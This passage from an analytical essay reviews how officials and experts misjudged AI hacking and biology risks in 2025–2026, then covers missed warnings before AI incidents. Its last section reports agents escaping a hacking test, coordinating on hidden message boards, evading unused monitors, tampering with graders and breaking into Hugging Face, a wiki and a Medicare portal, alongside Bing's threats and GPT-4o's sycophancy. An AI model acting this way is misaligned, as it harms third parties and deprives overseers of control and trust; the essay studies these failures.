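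The division of responsibility was a bigger problem. In Britain, the Institute measured AI's abilities, the National Cyber Security Centre advised businesses on defence, and the Bank of England and other regulators supervised banks, but nobody seems to have been responsible for working out what a doubling time of eight months meant for the banking system. In the United States, IAPS found that most assessments of AI's hacking skills still relied on developers' reports, and urged the government to build the capacity to run its own. European regulators depended on a foreign company for access to the model they were supposed to assess.

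Bailey gave a different reason for official caution. He said that rules introduced too early may miss their target or distort a technology's development, and that waiting too long may let things get out of control. Regulators do face this dilemma, but it does not explain why central bankers were unprepared for the subject. The Bank could easily have asked the Institute for a briefing in January, which would have been worthwhile even if a serious threat that year had been unlikely.

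The British authorities then changed their tone quickly. The Bank of England put Mythos on the agenda of a group that brings regulators and financial firms together, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the group declared the industry "prepared" on 22 April, eight days after Bailey's remarks in New York, though a body that exists partly to maintain confidence in banks would be unlikely to say anything else in public. Within another month, the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority were jointly warning that current models could already hack better, faster and more cheaply than a skilled person, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate*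 (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026) reported at the end of May that the Bank and the Authority still did not intend to regulate AI in finance.

### The case that officials overreacted

Many cybersecurity professionals thought the response was out of proportion, as Reuters reported on 20 May in *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026). Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but saw a large communication gap between practitioners and policymakers. He did not think the model's known effect in the field justified the reaction.

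An experienced vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos told Reuters that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months, if not years. On this view, the bottleneck was checking the reports, deciding which bugs mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior cybersecurity official at the FBI, said that most attackers did not use AI at all and had become very good without it. Mythos also needed a lot of computing power and skilled people to set it up, which limited who could use it.

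Good evidence supports the claim about finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations together disclosed 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million of free use, so older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

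The practitioners' argument makes the officials' surprise harder to excuse. If AI had for months been finding more flaws than people could fix, a central bank could have learned this from its own security staff or suppliers well before April.

The argument is weaker on exploiting flaws, where Mythos was well ahead of earlier models, and it barely addresses attackers with modest skills, who had the most to gain. The researcher who spoke to Reuters conceded that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than its predecessors. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for a working attack in the evening and had one by the next morning. On 11 May Google announced that it had caught a major criminal group using AI to find an unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale.

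### What happened in the autumn

For several months the practitioners looked right. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on several tests, and its release did not cause a catastrophe. Then attacks increased. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but nobody has established how many. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least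 October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

The British agency's findings support the practitioners, who had doubted that a model like Mythos would immediately allow attacks that had been out of reach. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Attackers were mostly pairing automated tools with cheap open models or buying access to better models from illicit resellers. The agency's account doesn't suggest that they had used an AI model of their own to break into well-defended banks.

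However, many organisations do not follow good security practice. IAPS cites a survey of 150 industrial equipment operators in which only 15% installed security updates at least monthly. When attacks become cheaper, attackers can try many more targets like these, so even a familiar method does more damage in total. Kaiser was right in May that most attackers did not use AI, but that can change within months when tools improve and prices fall.

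Anthropic was right that such capabilities would soon spread, and published figures gave a rough idea of when. In December 2025 the Institute had put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Counting from Opus 4.6 in February, that implied open models of similar ability between June and October. In the spring, IAPS used a seven-month gap for Chinese models to estimate that America's adversaries could match Opus 4.6 by September and Mythos by November. The rise that the British agency reported also started in September. One match could be luck, and better tools for running the models may have mattered as much as the models themselves. But the reasoning was sound and anyone could have followed it, so the rise in attacks and its rough timing were foreshadowed.

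Restricting Mythos could not have prevented most of the autumn's attacks, because the attackers mainly used other models. The restriction gave defenders a few months to fix their software, but not all of them benefited equally. In the spring, IAPS noticed that Anthropic's programme seemed to leave out the main manufacturers of the equipment that controls power grids and water systems.

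## Why did experts misjudge AI in biology in both directions?

AI raises much the same worry in biology as in hacking, that people with little training could do things that used to take years to learn. In 2025, specialists in the subject made two large errors in opposite directions. They expected AI to need at least five more years to match a top team of virologists on a written test, but it matched one within months. Later that year, they expected AI to help beginners in a laboratory far more than it did.

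### A test that AI had nearly passed

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated when AI would reach various abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The median respondent expected this after 2030. In April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group that had helped create the test, found that OpenAI's o3 could already do it.

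Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions matched to their specialties.

The experts' score looks low partly because the marking is strict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used the same test, describes questions with 4 to 10 statements, from which people must pick out all the true ones. If a question has six statements and errors are independent, the experts' 22.1% corresponds to judging 78% of the statements correctly, and o3's 43.8% to judging 87% correctly. o3 was clearly better than the experts, but by less than its doubled score suggests.

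Respondents who forecast "after 2030" were wrong mostly about how good AI already was, rather than how fast it would improve. According to the test's creators, publicly available models had overtaken expert virologists many months before anyone could confirm it. AI may not yet have equalled the top team when people answered, since the Forecasting Research Institute writes that this came "in the months after they were surveyed". But someone who knew that AI was already ahead of the typical virologist would have had little reason to think it needed five more years to match the best team. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 had made the same kind of mistake about poker.

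The respondents could not look up the answer, because nobody had published scores on the virology test. The survey began around December 2024, the same month that *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the existing research. Most of the evidence concerned whether AI helped people plan an attack. In one trial it described, the RAND Corporation gave some of 45 participants internet access and others internet access plus a language model. The plans of those with AI did not score significantly higher. The review concluded that the research was immature and that models at the time posed no immediate risk. Respondents to AI Digest's survey that winter also thought OpenAI was unlikely to raise its biological risk rating in 2025.

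This literature contained little information about how well the newest models answered hard questions on laboratory work. A virologist could have found out by paying for access to one and asking it about problems from their own laboratory. Released models are also public evidence, so the result was partly foreshadowed, although no published score showed how close AI was to the best team.

### What the experts thought a high score would mean

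The survey also shows how much the result would have raised the experts' estimates of risk. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched the top team on the virology test, slightly higher than the 1.25% they gave when they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

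These two estimates are hard to reconcile. The second assumes that people actually have a dangerous ability, while the first assumes a test result that might not lead to one. The experts seem to have treated a high score as a sign that AI could do nearly everything else.

The wording of the question may have encouraged this, because it asked people to imagine that AI had reached the score by early 2026. Anyone who didn't expect that until after 2030 had to imagine AI advancing much faster than they believed it was, which would be alarming for many reasons besides virology. AI reached the score early largely because it was already close, which is much weaker evidence of danger than rapid progress would have been.

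### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies what AI can do in biology, tested AI's practical value directly in a trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, with all the equipment they needed but hardly any instructions. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

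Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The table shows their median forecasts, which Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Who forecast | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
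|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. When Parry and colleagues ranked everyone by accuracy over 12 questions about the trial, the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. The sample included only 17 virologists, so their exact position is uncertain, but the trial's planners made the same kind of mistake. After consulting experts and running a pilot, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. One possible reason for these mistakes is that people who have done a procedure for years forget how many ways a beginner can get it wrong.

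The virologists greatly overestimated novices' success in general, but they expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, less than the superforecasters did. So they were the worst at predicting how many people would succeed, but perhaps not at predicting how much AI would help.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine people finished all three tasks, too few to measure the effect of AI precisely. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

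The trial was therefore consistent with the superforecasters' view that AI would double the success rate, but it refuted the forecasts of how many people would succeed. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, this would have happened about once in 280 trials.

AI looks better on measures where more participants succeeded. People with AI did better on four of the trial's five tasks, counting a warm-up and an extension. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without. On the easiest core task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after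 seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The trial is consistent with mid-2025 models giving novices a modest benefit, and makes a very large one unlikely.

Forecasters took the result seriously. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had given the original 0.3% when AI had already equalled the top team of virologists, which the earlier group of experts had thought would raise the risk fivefold. The two surveys used different people and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, but the comparison suggests that the test result worried experts less once it had actually happened.

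The forecasters also predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated its trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, and half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%. They agreed closely despite having only nine successes as evidence, and they expected AI to improve little.

### Why the test and the trial disagree

The virology test compared AI with experts, while the trial compared novices who had AI with novices who had the rest of the internet, including videos of people doing the work. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A model that outscores experts adds little for a novice who could have learned the same step from a video.

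The test also gives the model help that a novice might not, because an expert has written each question in technical language and included the facts that matter. A novice in a laboratory may not know which facts matter, and may be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one. Two-fifths of the people with AI never uploaded a picture to it. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI came to think it less helpful, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. But people who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so a lack of effort with the tools does not explain the result.

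Active Site's organisers compare the tests to memorising a driver's manual, which does not show how well someone drives. Developers make the same distinction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a high score on the virology test, but states that the test measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". METR's 2025 trial with experienced programmers found a similar gap between AI's test scores and its effect on the programmers' work.

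The study by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation because it also tested novices, but on problems solved at a computer instead of in a laboratory. It gave 57 people with little biology experience eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The participants used many of the same models as those in Active Site's trial, so newer AI cannot explain the better result.

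AI alone often did even better. The novices sometimes made its answers worse, which fits the view that much of the information a model could provide never reaches an inexperienced user. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concluded from the two studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

Something similar may be true of trained scientists. In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT published a survey of researchers who used AI a great deal. Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that these researchers found it less useful in the laboratory.

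### How much of the barrier was skill?

A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND gives reason to doubt the conclusion many readers drew from the trial, that novices lacked hands-on skill, which a language model can't supply. That conclusion would be reassuring if true, because better models would not make up for the missing skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' notebooks and their conversations with AI. They focused on choosing the right materials and method, a part of one core task that people could do entirely at a computer. According to the original data, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle.

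But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method. The success rate in the practical part was 41% among those 29, compared with 21% among all 56. The 41% may overstate the novices' practical skill, because the people who chose correctly were perhaps also better with their hands. Even so, about half of those who got as far as requesting materials were working from a plan that could not succeed, and AI had frequently given incorrect advice. Newer models no longer make several of those mistakes.

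So the models lacked some of the necessary knowledge, even though they beat most virologists on a knowledge test. Neither the virology test nor this other kind of problem needed a laboratory, but the test was still a poor guide to how the models would do on the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that trials with 2026 models could find a larger benefit, but in November they still described such trials as future work.

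Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that "hands-on skill" lumps together very different abilities. People can learn routine techniques in weeks, while the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They also work at SecureBio, which works to reduce biological risks, but Active Site's trial partly supports their argument. Without AI, 55% of novices completed a core task that the trial's planners had expected to be hard for anyone without personal instruction.

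In December 2025 the UK government drew a more alarming conclusion from other experiments, announcing that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the AI Security Institute's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. This is consistent with Active Site's result, in which four novices with AI also succeeded at hard tasks. But five without AI did too, and the risk depends on how many more people succeed because of AI.

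### What a score is evidence of

Outsiders can learn more from a low score on these tests than from a high one. If a model can't answer a virologist's questions, it probably can't guide a beginner through the work either. For years, companies could use low scores to argue that their models were safe. A co-author of the trial points out in a post for METR (2026) that they no longer can, because AI now beats experts on most biology tests. A high score doesn't show whether the model is useful in practice, or to whom.

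The forecasters in the first study did not know how well current models scored, while those in the second did not know how much such a score would matter to a novice. Checking the latest models would have corrected the first error but might have made the second worse, because a forecaster impressed by o3's 43.8% would have had more reason to predict a large benefit in the laboratory. RAND's trial was a better guide to how much AI would help a novice, because it had compared people with and without AI. It found little difference, though it used older models and a written task.

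The result of Active Site's trial was partly foreshadowed for the same reason. The superforecasters came closest to it. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters usually overestimate how much an intervention will change people's results. Someone who knew this but no biology could have improved on the median forecast.

Outsiders will usually have to rely on test scores, because trials are slow and expensive. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the virology test. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Better tests may narrow the gap between test scores and trial results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from the tidy images in published papers may miss the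 ambiguity of real results. METR's author suggests running trials about twice a year to check what the test scores mean, and relying on tests between trials only where a company could still tighten a model's safeguards after release.

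## What warnings did AI companies miss before their own incidents?

Unlike the forecasters who misjudged AI in biology, who were short of evidence, an AI company whose product misbehaves often turns out to have had evidence already. It may have been a user's complaint, a tester's unease or an alarm that somebody looked at and dismissed. Three incidents are documented well enough to separate what insiders knew from what outsiders could have known: the hostile replies of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, and an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into another company's systems in July 2026.

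### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft opened a chatbot for its Bing search engine to early users on 7 February 2023, and within about a week they were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. When one student published the chatbot's confidential instructions, it told him its rules mattered more than not harming him. On 16 February, Kevin Roose of the New York Times published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

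A user of Microsoft's support forum had reported something similar nearly three months earlier, in November 2022. The user complained that a chatbot called Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for the Bing chatbot, was being rude. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen. The complaint had no visible effect, and few people knew of it until Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, publicised it after the launch.

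Microsoft told The Verge that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, and that those tests had helped it improve the new Bing. The complaint might therefore have concerned an older model, though later reporting makes that less likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4, the model behind the new Bing, in India in 2022. Microsoft had not waited for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and still did not stop the wider release. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in India, then confirmed it.

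Outsiders could easily miss one complaint on a help forum. Microsoft had less excuse, but it was in a hurry to challenge Google, and users' ratings were reassuring. On 15 February, Microsoft reported that 71% of ratings of the chatbot's answers were positive, and that trouble came mainly in conversations of 15 or more questions. Two days later, it limited conversations to five questions. Setting that limit at launch would have cost very little money, so even a modest chance that the complaint was accurate would have justified it.

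Public evidence partly foreshadowed the incident. Anyone who found the complaint could have guessed the kind of behaviour to expect. Microsoft's earlier chatbot, Tay, had also shown how quickly the public would try to provoke a chatbot. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day in 2016, after users taught it to post offensive messages. But only Microsoft and OpenAI could have known how often test users had received hostile replies.

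### GPT-4o's flattery

Good ratings misled OpenAI too. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they told it, including foolish business plans and decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear.

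According to the post-mortem, the update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it before the full release had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its published rules already required its models to avoid it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because the test results and user feedback were good. The post-mortem calls this the wrong decision.

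OpenAI blamed several changes that it had made together, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To train a model this way, a company scores its answers and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the score is:

score = quality + w × approval

Here w is the weight the company gives users' approval. If an honest answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.7 and 0.9, the honest answer scores higher when w is below one-third. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, and many rounds can turn a slight advantage into a habit. This matches OpenAI's explanation that the new reward had weakened its main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

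The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem because, like training, it measured approval. If people like flattery, a more flattering model will look like an improvement in both. OpenAI therefore had less evidence for the update than it seemed to have, and the testers' unease was the only warning that came from a different kind of observation.

Researchers had described this effect well before 2025. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that their largest model agreed with the user's stated view over 90% of the time on some kinds of question. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, showed that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and that models trained on such preferences learn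 to flatter. In November 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues published a simulation of training on user feedback, the method OpenAI would later blame. Their models learned to manipulate users who were easy to manipulate, even when only 2% of users were, and behaved normally with everyone else, so the problem would barely affect an average rating.

Research partly foreshadowed GPT-4o's flattery by indicating that training a model on users' approval would probably make it sycophantic. OpenAI knew about both this research and the approval-based reward it had added, but outsiders did not learn about the reward until OpenAI published its post-mortem.

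*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that even the version restored by the rollback played a major part in users' delusions and in suicides that a chatbot had encouraged. Its author admits writing the essay "furiously over the course of an afternoon", and a model's share of the blame in such cases is hard to establish. But if the essay is right, the April update was an extreme case of a problem that OpenAI had not removed.

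### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August, give the sequence of events:

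- Late May: A team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another. The team also saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to.
- 27 June: A security alarm went off. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
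- 5 July: After the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By the next day, agents had regained access to the internet and started a new board.
- 11–13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
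- 17 July: OpenAI, which was a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: Another alarm led OpenAI to investigate and to stop the ExploitGym runs.
- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

The first sighting came more than six weeks before the intrusion, and the June alarm two weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

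The main failure was that nobody put the observations together. The team that saw the board in May did not get word of it to the leaders who handled the July outage. The June responders also knew about the board, but OpenAI writes that eight days later neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to those leaders. The signals were scattered, as they were before Pearl Harbor, but OpenAI's were all inside one company and concerned the same agents.

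The decision of 27 June is the hardest to judge fairly. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an alarm about apparent hacking was expected, and the staff on call may have seen many that meant nothing. But the test did not call for a message board. Agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to cooperate, so the isolation had failed, whatever they were cooperating on.

OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold five weeks after the public disclosure. Even without counting the harm to Hugging Face, a three-day stop in June would have been worthwhile if it had about a one-in-twelve chance of preventing that delay.

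A short stop might not have been enough, though. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI interrupted its tests and repaired the flaws it had found, but the agents got around the repairs within about a day. The responders had treated the outage as a security problem, but the agents' behaviour was part of the cause. The model behind most of the activity had been in training while the first board existed, so wiping the board did not remove what the model had learned from using it.

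OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to identify its own agents as the source. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because it had not alerted the researchers running the tests. For three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI seems to have considered itself at most a possible victim.

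### Why the agents did it, and why no monitor caught them

Both OpenAI and its outside reviewers attribute the agents' behaviour partly to impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. ExploitGym's developers had estimated that 30% to 40% of its targets were impossible to break into in the intended way. A benchmark with many impossible tasks can still be useful, but it also tests what an agent does when it cannot succeed honestly.

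OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. When an agent reached a correct answer by tampering with its surroundings, the automatic grader sometimes gave it full marks, which made the agent more likely to tamper again. Nobody looked for the resulting rise in cheating until after the incident, when OpenAI measured it from training records it had held for weeks.

OpenAI had tools that might have caught the agents. It used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal programming work, but not during these tests. It had also switched off the safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, because refusals would have kept the tests from measuring how well the models could hack. That doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, since a monitor that only reads and raises alarms need not interfere with the measurement.

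OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and some called it unethical. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, and it had improved the monitors used in its investigation to recognise exactly this behaviour. Monitors usually do better on incidents their builders have studied than on new ones. An earlier alert would also have helped only if OpenAI's staff acted on it, and they had failed to act on an alarm in June.

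### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

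The reviewers also corrected OpenAI's (2026) first announcement, which had said that the models were trying to steal the test's solutions. They found that the agents already had a way to produce the required answers. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the operation gained them nothing.

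Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report did not include the exact instructions the agents received. The reviewers wrote that the instructions clearly limited the agents to one intended way of solving each task, so a misunderstanding of the rules does not explain what they did.

The reviewers describe the limits of their work at length. They spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on that model. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the report, but the reviewers wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

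The review's greatest limit is its coverage of the missed warnings. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed that it would not assess how effective the company's safeguards or its own investigation were. The reviewers concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine why nobody had passed on the sighting in May. Almost everything outsiders know about how OpenAI handled its early warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. Its account is embarrassing enough to be credible, but in it OpenAI gives no cause for the silence in May and says the review of that question is unfinished.

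### The incidents that came to light later

On 28 July OpenAI wrote that its review had so far found no other activity as severe or as large as the intrusion at Hugging Face. The review had found a few cases in which models used other people's exposed login details. The list of cases grew over the next three months.

In one case, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's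 leaders had known about it for weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also reported that the company had kept quiet.

OpenAI's reason for keeping quiet about the wiki posts was that it had seen them as a research finding, like those already described in its published research and its notes on GPT-5.6, whereas the Hugging Face intrusion had harmed another company. That distinction is reasonable up to a point. But the agents had again used somebody else's website as a message board, and familiarity is a poor reason not to disclose behaviour that has just led to a serious incident. Sociologists call getting used to problems in this way the normalisation of deviance.

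Later in September, the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent had obtained both public and non-public files. Officials were also investigating whether it had affected three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay in reporting it. He said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI may not have caused all of the delay, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported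 that emails and texts showed delays in Canberra too.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most dated from May or June and that the company discovered and disclosed them only months later. The four newest cases all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. The table compares four incidents from 2026.

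| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When OpenAI disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20–21 July |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | June | By September | September |
| Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | October |
| AI grader that tried to submit fraudulent reports | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October |

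In the wallet case, most of the delay came before OpenAI knew that anything had happened. Hugging Face's own security team noticed the intrusion there and announced it, so OpenAI could compare the announcement with its own records. The owner of a forgotten wallet or an unused wiki is much less likely to notice an intrusion. The October case suggests that detection has improved, but one quick discovery cannot show how many incidents OpenAI still misses.

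### What outsiders could have known

OpenAI had published the closest precedent almost two years before the 2026 incident. Its September 2024 safety report on the o1 model describes a hacking test in which the target had failed to start. The model found a fault in the test's infrastructure, used it to start the target, and obtained the answer. OpenAI judged this harmless but noted that the model, finding its goal impossible, had gathered more resources and used them in an unexpected way. The 2026 incident also began with a hacking test and an impossible task.

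Other evidence showed that cheating was common. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. Other researchers had found that reasoning models would tamper with a chess program to avoid losing. By the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited serious flaws in real software. Someone who combined these facts could have predicted that an agent would eventually cheat on a test by breaking into a computer system.

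Most people discounted reports of AI cheating because nothing bad had followed from them. In the 22 months between the o1 report and the Hugging Face intrusion, companies and researchers described many cases, nearly all of them confined to a test. A reader could reasonably have concluded that cheating was a nuisance for people who build benchmarks. The reports also described agents acting alone, whereas the agents in the July 2026 intrusion shared their discoveries and divided up the work.

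Even specialists did not expect an attack on this scale. Cotra, who had written for years about AI systems that might deceive their makers, titled her personal account of the review *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one.

OpenAI described models that had escaped from their test environments to deliver finished work, but it did so in the same week that it disclosed the intrusion, too late to serve as a warning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, noted that people learned of these escapes because the models reported them. Models might also escape for other reasons without anyone finding out, in which case a company's count of escapes would be too low.

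Published evidence therefore partly foreshadowed that an agent would escape from a test and do damage. But the decisive warnings of the intrusion at Hugging Face were the message board, the unauthorised internet access and the alarm in June, and OpenAI made none of them public before August.

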